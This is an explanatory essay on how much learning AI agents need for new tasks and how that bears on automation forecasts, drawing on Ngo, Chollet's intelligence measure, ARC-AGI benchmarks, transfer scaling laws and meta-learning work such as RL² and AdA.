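# How much an AI agent must learn before it can do a new task, and what that means for forecasts of automation

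## Two ways for a machine to become good at many tasks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can become good at a task in two ways. Its developers can build or train it for that task, as the makers of chess programs do. Or it can learn the task with a little practice by reusing what it learnt elsewhere, as an experienced bookkeeper who changes employers needs only a week or two to learn the new firm's accounts. Forecasts of automation depend on which way is possible, because an economy contains a vast number of tasks and firms keep changing them. The pace of automation therefore depends partly on how much a system still has to learn, and how much work people have to do for it, for each new task.

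Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called the two routes the task-based approach and the generalisation-based approach. Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was making the strongest case he could that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, might threaten humanity's existence. Readers who reject that conclusion can still use the distinction. On the task-based approach, an AI does well at many tasks because its developers have optimised it for each of them. On the generalisation-based approach, it can do new tasks with "little or no task-specific training", though this phrase turned out to need clarifying.

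### Models, training and agents

A *model* is a computer program that takes an input, such as a paragraph or a photograph, and produces an output, such as a label, a prediction or more text. Most models today are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple connected units. The *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. *Training* sets the weights. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output was from the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

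*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of general-purpose models do this in stages. In pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not tailor it to any particular job. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights further, usually with a smaller dataset that the developers chose for a purpose. The report's example is a general-purpose model that receives extra training on a large collection of radiological images.

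*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward and penalty. The system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *In-context learning* does not change the weights. The model picks up a pattern from its input, which may contain a few worked examples from a user or a record of what has happened so far, and it loses what it learned once that text is gone.

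*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little to no human oversight, for example by creating files or doing things on the web. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word more loosely, for any system that acts and receives rewards, such as a program that plays chess against itself.

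### Electricity, game players and language models

Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity. Electricity is powerful and general, but engineers had to design the lamp, the motor and the refrigerator separately. AI could spread the same way, with a general learning method and separate development for each use. His examples were the game-playing agents of the late 2010s, which reinforcement learning had made extremely strong at the particular games they were trained on.

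AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, shows how close the analogy is. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights with no knowledge of a game except the rules. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore continuations and choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the result better and gives higher ratings to the moves that the search rated highly. The team repeated this adjustment 700,000 times on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total.

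The same algorithm, with almost identical settings, mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess on a larger board). The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, and each instance could play only that game. The chess instance was never trained on shogi, and nothing it learnt about attacking a king was transferred to the shogi instance.

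Ngo illustrated the generalisation-based approach with two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and its much larger successor GPT-3 (2020). OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, then gave it tests it had not been specifically trained for. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 broke the existing records on several of them. On LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 63.2%, compared with a previous best of 59.2% and human scores above 95%.

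GPT-2's records without fine-tuning were in language modelling, which is next-word prediction or something near it, so Ngo slightly overstated its results when he wrote that it had reached the state of the art on many other language tasks. Specialised systems still did better at question answering, summarisation and translation, where OpenAI described GPT-2's scores as "far from state-of-the-art". It was still surprising that a model trained only to continue text could do these tasks at all, and that a user only had to phrase the input in the right way.

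In a March 2022 conversation with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explained why he thinks the two kinds of system would differ internally. In a narrow domain, a system can memorise rules of thumb or store all the information it needs in its weights. Memorisation is not enough for a system that gets only a couple of demonstrations, has to cope with many different environments, or must work towards something for weeks. Such a system has to do more with less information. This is more an intuition about mechanism than a finding, and Ngo told Filan that nobody yet understands in detail how general intelligence works.

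### Why the distinction is a spectrum

Ngo did not think every system fits cleanly into one category, and he gave AlphaZero as an example. It trained by playing against itself, and by his account its developers then tested it against humans. If the task is "win at chess", training and test were the same, and AlphaZero is a pure product of the task-based approach. But if the task is "beat human players", it had no practice against them and had to generalise from games against itself.

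The matches that Silver and colleagues reported were in fact against other programs, which doesn't weaken the point and may strengthen it. AlphaZero's opponent at chess was Stockfish, a champion engine that examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. Stockfish judged positions by features that human experts had written and tuned over many years, so it was quite unlike the only opponent AlphaZero had trained against, which was itself. In 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Whether this counts as generalisation depends on how narrowly one defines a task.

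The language models have the same trouble from the other end. GPT-2 had no training *for* translation, but some web pages contain sentences alongside their translations, and many contain questions with answers underneath. OpenAI gave this as the explanation of its results: a varied enough collection of text includes natural demonstrations of many tasks, so a model that learns to predict all of it gets some practice at each. The quality of GPT-2's writing followed its prior experience (everything it had learnt before it met the request). On subjects that fill the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and on technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. So a sceptic can describe GPT-2 as a system trained on a thousand tasks at once, thinly. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

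 a fair description, and it still leaves something to explain, because nobody at OpenAI had to decide in advance which thousand.

Current systems mix the two approaches. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from work done after pre-training, which includes refining models for specific tasks, and from using more computation when the models run. The same model may therefore be good at competition mathematics because it was trained heavily on mathematics, and able to draft a letter to a landlord because of what it learned from the web. The two labels apply better to a system's ability at a particular task than to the system as a whole.

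### What "little training" leaves open

Several people who commented on Ngo's draft had difficulty with the phrase "little or no task-specific training". Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, took it to mean that a system generalises if humans need to put in little effort to get it to do a new task. Ngo replied that he also meant little effort by the agent. He had in mind an agent that learns a new task in weeks or months of subjective time, which is how long the learning would take if the agent played or worked at normal speed. Agents that learnt StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, had needed centuries of subjective time.

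The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about AlphaZero. Experts spent decades building the older chess engines, which Silver and colleagues say could not be adapted to other problems without significant human effort. AlphaZero needed almost nothing from its makers except the rules of shogi and a way to encode the board, so by Shlegeris's reading it learned the game with little task-specific training. By Ngo's reading it needed an enormous amount, because it trained on billions of shogi positions, far more than any human will ever see.

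Adam Gleave, a third researcher in the exchange, cared more about whether the system can succeed at the task cheaply than about who does the practising. He counted human time and compute time as separate inputs to the price, which let him compare different ways of producing the same skill. An advantage of his test is that a business would recognise it. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating the practice games, or about 20,000 chip-hours. Whether that is cheap depends on what chips cost and what a chess program that strong is worth.

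However, if computation becomes ten times cheaper, an agent that needs centuries of practice becomes cheap to train on Gleave's test, even though it learns no faster. Ngo's reading accounts for this difference. It hardly matters for games, because a computer can generate as many games as anyone will pay for. But nobody can generate thousands of complete careers in charge of a company, which is why Ngo thought that a job like chief executive would require generalisation. Eric Drexler, by contrast, held that the task-based approach can extend to very complex work.

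### Three quantities in an accounts office

We can draw three measures from this exchange. *Human effort* is the hours people spend preparing the system for the task, including writing instructions, labeling examples, building a simulation or programming a way to grade the results. *Agent effort* is the amount of practice the agent needs, measured in actions, examples or hours of play. *Compute* is the computation used to learn the task, including any private reasoning the agent does while learning, measured in operations or money.

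Suppose a plumbing supplier wants an agent to handle its invoicing. The agent must read delivery notes, apply each customer's discount, add tax, and enter the result in the ledger. The firm could teach it in several ways. The figures below are invented to show how the quantities can vary independently.

| Way of teaching the agent | Human effort | Agent effort | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on old invoices that staff have checked and labelled | 300 hours | 6,000 invoices | $40 |
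| Reinforcement learning on simulated orders, with a ready-made simulator | 15 hours | 500,000 invoices | $6,000 |
| Written instructions and examples in the model's input, then corrections | 15 hours | 30 invoices | $90 |

On Shlegeris's reading, simulated practice and written instructions are tied, since each takes 15 hours of somebody's time. On Ngo's, they differ by a factor of more than 16,000. On Gleave's, we can't rank all three methods without knowing the hourly wage in the accounts office. The 15 hours for simulated practice could also become 1,500 if no ready-made simulator exists, because programmers would have to write a fake plumbing business with believable customers.

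Elapsed time, the calendar time from first meeting the task to doing it well enough, can't be read from any of these columns. The half-million simulated invoices might run overnight, while the 30 real ones could take a week if the firm sends out only six a day and the agent has to wait for each correction.

The instructions look cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the model's prior experience. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The plumbing firm, like every other user, pays a tiny share of that, and none of the money was spent on training the model specifically for invoices.

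Every number in the table also depends on what counts as having learnt invoicing. After seeing 30 invoices, an agent might get 95 in 100 right, but need thousands more before it gets 999 in 1,000 right. If the firm then buys a competitor with its own discounts and ledger, the owner has to decide whether this is a new task or the old one with different numbers.

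## Deciding what counts as a new task and as having learnt it

The owner can give the agent the acquired firm's invoices and measure how much it still has to learn, without first deciding whether they are a new task. If it meets her standard on the first day, the new discounts and ledger were not a new task for this agent in any sense that costs money. If it needs 20 more invoices, or 2,000, that number measures how new the task was.

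The quantity to measure is the smallest amount of task-specific learning that a system with given prior experience needs to reach a stated success threshold. It has to be the smallest amount because well-chosen examples can teach the same agent in a fraction of the time that badly chosen ones take. Any trial therefore gives an upper limit, since someone may later find a better way to teach. Human effort, agent effort and compute can substitute for one another, so a tester has to minimise one while capping the others. The owner might ask how few invoices the agent needs, given at most 15 hours of staff time and $100 of compute.

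The agent has to reach the success threshold, which covers reliability as well as performance, on invoices it has not practised on. Short tests are misleading because an agent that is right 90% of the time will still get 20 invoices in a row right about once in eight tries. The owner would need to see 59 correct invoices in a row before she could say that an agent with accuracy below 95% had less than a 5% chance of producing that run.

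### How the threshold can change the winner

Suppose two agents use the same learning algorithm. Agent A has already done the invoicing for another plumbing supplier, and agent B has not. These invented figures show the share of unseen invoices each agent gets right after different amounts of practice at the new firm.

| Invoices practised | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 6% |
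| 50 | 68% | 30% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 200 | 82% | 80% |
| 400 | 88% | 95% |
| 800 | 92% | 97% |
| 1,600 | 95% | 98% |

With a threshold of 50%, A needs 10 invoices and B needs 100, so A learns ten times faster. With a threshold of 95%, A needs 1,600 and B needs 400, so B learns four times faster. This might happen if A's old employer subtracted the discount after adding tax and the new one subtracts it before. A's old habit gives the right total on simple orders but the wrong one on the rest, and A is slow to lose it. Researchers call this kind of interference from earlier learning *negative transfer*.

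The claim that A learns a task faster than B is incomplete without a threshold for the level of performance that counts as having learnt it, and that threshold must be based on what the job requires. An office where a clerk checks every invoice can accept a lower threshold than one that sends invoices straight to customers.

### Five ways to measure what earlier learning was worth

Reinforcement learning researchers have long compared agents that have useful earlier experience with agents that lack it. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys this work and describes five measures for the comparison. The last column gives the value of each measure for the two agents, calculated by joining the points in the table above with straight lines.

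| Measure | What it compares | Agent A against agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Performance before any practice on the new task | 33 points higher |
| Time to threshold | Practice needed to reach a set level | 90 fewer invoices at 50%, 1,200 more at 95% |
| Final performance | The level at which learning flattens out | 3 points lower, if both have flattened out by 1,600 |
| Total reward | Everything earned during practice | 36 more correct invoices in the first 100, about 12 fewer in the first 1,600 |
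| Transfer ratio | The gain in total reward, divided by the total reward without transfer | 1.3 over the first 100, −0.01 over the first 1,600 |

Each measure has a weakness. Jumpstart measures the agent before it has learnt anything about the new task, so it contains no information about learning. Final performance is hard to establish, because a curve that looks flat may still be rising slowly, as A's is. The transfer ratio depends on the length of the trial and on the scoring scheme. If the firm gave each agent one extra point for every invoice attempted, right or wrong, the ratio over the first 100 invoices would fall from 1.3 to about 0.3, even though both agents had done the same work as before.

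Time to threshold is closest to the quantity defined above, and the two curves show its weakness. Taylor and Stone thought that testing a range of thresholds would be more representative, though it would produce a curve instead of a single number. They recommended using several measures together, and warned that none of the five allows comparisons between domains. For example, a count of 400 invoices can't be compared with a count of 400 games of shogi.

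### Whether to charge for the earlier training

Suppose agent A practised on 5,000 invoices at its first employer. Taylor and Stone distinguished two ways of counting them. *Target task time* counts only practice on the new task, treating the earlier practice as already done, so A reaches 50% after 10 invoices. *Total time* includes the earlier practice, so A needs 5,010 invoices, while B needs 100.

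Total time matters to a trainer deciding whether it is quicker to teach the easier job first or go straight to the harder one. If someone put A through the first job only to prepare it for the second, the plan was a bad one. Target task time matters to someone who has an agent with previous experience and wants to know how much more it needs. Taylor and Stone noticed that most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person to choose the earlier task, as a trainer would, but that the evaluations left out the time spent on it. This made the methods look better than a trainer would have found them.

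A firm that rents a ready-made model is in the second position, because the developer has already paid for the training. A forecast of how fast firms will automate their tasks with existing models should therefore take prior experience as given, as the definition above does.

A developer can reduce the measured learning to zero by having the agent practise before measurement begins. An agent that has trained on half a million imitation plumbing invoices will need no practice on real ones, and a tester who doesn't know about the imitations will conclude that it learns very fast.

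### Chollet's formula

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, addressed this loophole in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task if they can give it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of the ability to learn. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. *Priors* are the relevant information the system holds at the start, whether it learnt it or a programmer put it there. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test departs from what the training examples required.

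Chollet put the three on one scale by measuring information as the length of computer programs. The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols, written H, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A program is also a string, so it has a complexity too. We can also measure the length of the shortest program that prints one string when given another as input.

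The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it at the required threshold. Priors are the fraction of the solution's complexity that the system already accounts for in its starting state. Chollet measured experience by adding up how much the new data at each training step could shorten the part of the solution still missing. Irrelevant data adds nothing to this total, and neither does repeated data that the system has already absorbed. For a slow learner that still needs the repetition, the data counts each time.

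Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a task's solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Chollet illustrated the idea with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed, because it keeps the examples' positions, which the shortest program discards.

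For a set of tasks, Chollet's measure of intelligence is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The central term is a fraction, generalisation difficulty (GD) divided by priors (P) plus experience (E), so a system scores highly when it gets far beyond its examples using little information. C is a particular course of training, and $p_C$ is the probability that the system goes through it. The sum over C includes only the courses that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, the threshold for task T, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half the credit. $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on that task. The last step averages over all the tasks.

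As an invented example, suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and two systems both reach the threshold after receiving 300 bits of relevant information in training. The first held 600 bits of the solution at the start, and its generalisation difficulty is 0.2, so its fraction is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.22. The second held only 200 bits, and its difficulty is 0.5, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. They have the same skill, but the second scores 4.5 times as high because it started with less of the solution. A system built with the complete solution would have a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it would score zero however well it performed.

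This last case depends on a distinction that is useful even without the formula. A system shows *system-centric* generalisation when it handles situations it has not met before, and *developer-aware* generalisation when those situations are also new to its developers. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The puzzles could be new to the program, but Thomas Evans, who wrote it, knew what such puzzles were like and had worked out how to solve them. Chollet thinks that in such cases it is the developers who have solved the test. Stockfish, with its expert-written rules, is a milder case because it meets positions that nobody has seen.

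### Objections to the formula

No program can compute algorithmic complexity, or even stay within a fixed distance of it for all strings, as Gurevich (2024) pointed out in *On a measure of intelligence*. Finding a 400-bit program that produces a string shows that the string's complexity is at most 400 bits, but it is harder to show that no shorter program exists. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof that no formal system can prove that a string's complexity is at least a given number, once that number is large enough. Chollet's measure shares this problem with an earlier one by Legg and Hutter, who conceded in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that theirs could not be turned directly into a test.

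Gurevich's other technical objection, which would hold even if complexity were computable, is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but Chollet's terms are ratios, and adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, one language gives a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a second language every length is greater by a million, so the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100 and the same task has a difficulty of almost 1. A million is an extreme figure, and Gurevich accepted that one could in principle choose a fixed language with little built into it. But the constant is roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, which can easily exceed the length of a program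 for a small puzzle.

The formula also leaves out computation. Two systems that learn from the same information get the same score, even if one uses a thousand times as much computation. Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as factors others might add, but considered information the most useful place to start. This is a large omission for a forecast of automation, because a firm pays for chips as well as data.

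Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real phenomenon the formula is supposed to correspond to, given how loosely people use the word "intelligence". The question is a fair one for a theory of intelligence but a minor one here, because a forecaster needs to know what it takes to teach a system a job, whatever the ability is called.

These objections weaken Chollet's practical advice less than they weaken his formula. He admitted that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience. This comparison does not require measuring program lengths, but it does require tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have prepared for. Such tasks are hard to find, and keeping them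 unfamiliar is harder still.

### Testing whether a task is new

Chollet's paper introduced a collection of such tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each is a puzzle in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule from about three examples. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the designers kept some puzzles private. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small video games, called environments, that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules.

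*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a test of whether environments are novel relative to each other. The designers checked whether a single program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If it could, the environments were probably too similar. The test is a practical version of Chollet's program-length measure.

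This test is lenient. Suppose the shortest programs for two games are 400 lines each, or 800 together. If 300 of those lines do the same work in both games, a joint program needs 500 lines. That is 37.5% shorter, so the games pass as distinct although they share most of their logic. They would fail only if the joint program were 400 lines long, which would mean that the second game needed no extra code. If the programs are 600 and 200 lines long, the pair can't fail at all, because a joint program needs at least the 600 lines that the longer game requires. The test therefore catches only near-copies. A short joint program shows that two games overlap, but, for the reason Chaitin's theorem gives, failing to find one doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

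More importantly, the program comparison covers only the environments available to the designers. They also required each game to be unlike existing video games and excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". But a model's prior experience includes much of the web, and nobody can write a solution program for everything in it.

Another way to test novelty is by date. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol completed a daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read about it. That doesn't make the task new in the sense that matters, because the game is a sequel and years of advice about the original were already online.

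### When a private test is no longer new

Tasks that were once new can become familiar to models, as ARC's history shows. When the foundation was verifying the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as arrays of numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC or explain that the numbers stood for colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model.

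The inference is sound but limited. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web text without anyone at Google intending it. The slip shows that the model had learnt the format. It isn't evidence that the model had seen the private puzzles or their answers, and it doesn't show how much of the score depended on familiarity.

The foundation's larger worry is that developers can train a model for the test without any leaked answers. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. This can produce millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, some of the generated puzzles will closely resemble each private one, and a model trained on them all will have little or nothing left to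 work out during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally", though it has shown no developer's training data to prove it.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning team in this open competition relied heavily on generated puzzles to train its system, which scored 24% on fully private ones. The system also trained further on the examples in each test puzzle, so the score doesn't separate the effect of preparation in advance from that of adaptation during the test.

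If the agent had practised on imitations of every kind of supplier, it would handle the acquired firm's ledger at once, and the plumbing supplier's owner would be satisfied. But a forecaster has to distinguish this agent from one that adapts to new tasks. Someone built the generator and the automatic checker used for practice, and would have to build new ones for insurance claims or hospital rotas, while a system that adapts would not need them.

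For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed its split between public and private games. It published only 25, as a demonstration, and held back 110 that are harder and deliberately different. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show that scores on them are meaningless. The official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems prepared for these particular games or for this general type of game. The foundation promises to enforce this only "to the extent possible", since it can't inspect a company's training data.

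When *ARC-AGI-3* came out, the best models scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the private environments, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved more of its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize considers this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the scores, because the private games differ so much from the published ones. Training on generated games of the same broad kind is harder to rule out. ARC Prize offers no evidence either way, and a model with such training could get the same score as one without it.

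## Finding where the learning takes place

A high score on an unfamiliar game may come from learning that happened before the test or during it. To find out which, we have to look at what changes in the system as it learns. Training changes the weights, but a model can also keep the same weights and get more text to read, more time to reason, or a file of notes from last week. All of these use prior experience to reduce the work a new task takes, but they differ in how long the learning lasts and how much work it takes to reuse. This difference matters to the owner of the plumbing supplier if she teaches her agent a new discount on Monday and it forgets the discount by Tuesday.

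### Fine-tuning

A model keeps what it learns through fine-tuning until someone retrains it or goes back to an older copy. The model doesn't have to see the examples again, so using the skill a second time costs no more than running any other model of that size.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data earlier training can replace. They taught Python, a programming language, to language models of many sizes. Some models started from random weights, and others had already trained on ordinary English text. For each pre-trained model, the team worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict unseen code equally well. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*. When Python was scarce, a short formula fitted the results:

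$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ is the fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of weights in the model. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, so the earlier English was worth roughly 470 times the Python the model received. Hernandez and colleagues' chart gives about 1,000 times for the same case, so the formula is only approximate, even within the range of the experiments.

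Because α is small, ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by only about half. Earlier training helps most when examples are few, and it can even do harm when they are plentiful. Models with about a million weights did worse after pre-training than models that started from scratch, once both had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*. They thought that better settings might fix it and that large models might not have the problem. Agent A's learning curve at the plumbing supplier was similar, since its old habits helped at first and got in the way later. The experiments covered only Python, so the numbers may not carry over to other skills.

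The formula has no term for what general training can never teach. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that does:

$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here L is the model's error, p is the amount of pre-training data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents differ from those above. As pre-training grows, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero, but G, the *transfer gap*, stays the same. A developer can make up for missing examples of the task with more general data if G is close to zero, but if G is large, only examples of the task itself will bring the error down. This matters for forecasts because bigger general models will do little for a job with a large gap until someone collects data from that job.

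### Learning from the input

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated their formula to a model the size of GPT-3 trained on a single character of Python, and estimated that transfer would be worth 370 million characters of data. They called this estimate speculative, and it lies far outside the range of their experiments, but it offers a reason why a very large model might need hardly any examples of a new task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that in 2020 GPT-3 had already adapted to a broad range of tasks from a few demonstrations in its input, with its weights fixed.

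In-context learning lasts only while the text is in the model's input, so someone has to supply the text again for each new use and pay for the model to read it. The input also has a maximum length, called the *context window*, so the more old experience it holds, the less room there is for new experience.

Continuing a pattern from three examples is a modest kind of learning. Current context windows can hold the record of many hours of work, and it would be more useful if an agent could work out from that record how an unfamiliar workplace operates. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six domains. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each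 question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learnt becomes wrong.

A strong model can score well here without learning anything, so the team ran each system twice, once with its accumulated record and once with a fresh start on every question. They define *gain* as the points the record adds, as a share of the points the system missed without it. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without the record and 55 with it has made up 15 of the 60 points it missed, a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input, had an average gain of 25.4%.

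Agents often stuck to a wrong belief they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. None learnt much from a series of epidemiological studies, although experts had judged the hidden pattern learnable. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do better.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, looked more closely at what a model takes from its record. They tested a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings. The tasks involved fixing bugs in one code library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. The team gave the agent one task at a time and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without any record and 49.4% of the time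 with records of earlier attempts in its input.

The agent's success rate depended on which attempts the software kept in its record. On the file tasks, the agent succeeded 78% of the time when the record held only successful attempts, and 63% when it could also include failures. On the code library, however, keeping failures helped.

The record saved the agent from looking things up again, so it consulted the documentation less, explored less and finished sooner. But the agent also checked its work less often. On the database repairs, it submitted more and more answers without first running a query, and on the last task of one sequence it did so in all 16 attempts. An invoicing agent with the same habit would apply last month's discount without opening the customer's file.

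### Training an agent to learn quickly

GPT-3's in-context learning was a by-product of training it to predict text. Developers can also train for fast learning directly, by giving an agent a series of unfamiliar tasks and rewarding its performance over a short period of practice on each. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. Suppose the task is to choose between two levers with unknown payouts 20 times. After each pull, the network receives its last action and the reward as input, so the hidden state can keep a tally. After the twentieth pull, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour whatever raised the total reward. The hidden state is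 then reset, and the next pair of levers has different payouts.

Trying both levers and then staying with the better one works on every pair, whereas remembering that the left lever was better doesn't help next time, when it may not be. Over thousands of pairs, the slow training builds that strategy into the weights. The weights can then stay fixed while the network learns about a new pair within a few pulls, through its hidden state alone.

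*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work, explains that the agent learns to explore because the algorithm maximizes its total reward over several rounds. An early attempt that earns nothing can still raise that total if it helps the agent do better later. On small problems, RL² came close to algorithms that people had designed and proved optimal in certain respects. Duan and colleagues also got it to work on a vision-based navigation task.

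*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the largest demonstration, in which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a layout, some objects, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The software can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to discover it by experiment.

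A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. Then the objects go back to where they started, but AdA keeps its memory of what happened. In training, it got between one and six trials at each task before the software cleared its memory and gave it a new task. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team's software kept choosing tasks near the limit of what AdA could do. AdA used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because a plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in this world.

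The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on, drawn from the same generator, and on 30 written by hand. With its weights fixed, AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-written tasks, the team compared it with trained human players. The typical score rose with practice for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of score levels is less reliable than the comparison of how quickly scores rose.

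AdA's training determined both what it could learn and how long it could go on learning. People could solve a puzzle that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. XLand's generator almost never produces that situation. AdA also stopped improving after 13 trials, while a version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 trials per task, kept improving for more than half an hour.

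Ngo's measure counts the agent's own practice, and by that measure AdA needs only minutes for a new task in XLand. It gained this ability through 100 billion steps of training on a pool of 25 billion tasks. If a step is one of the 7.5 observations that AdA makes each second, this comes to more than 400 years of play. The developers did this training once, and AdA now needs little practice for each later XLand task. They would have to train again to build an agent that learns office work in the same way, and they would first need a program that generates simulated offices.

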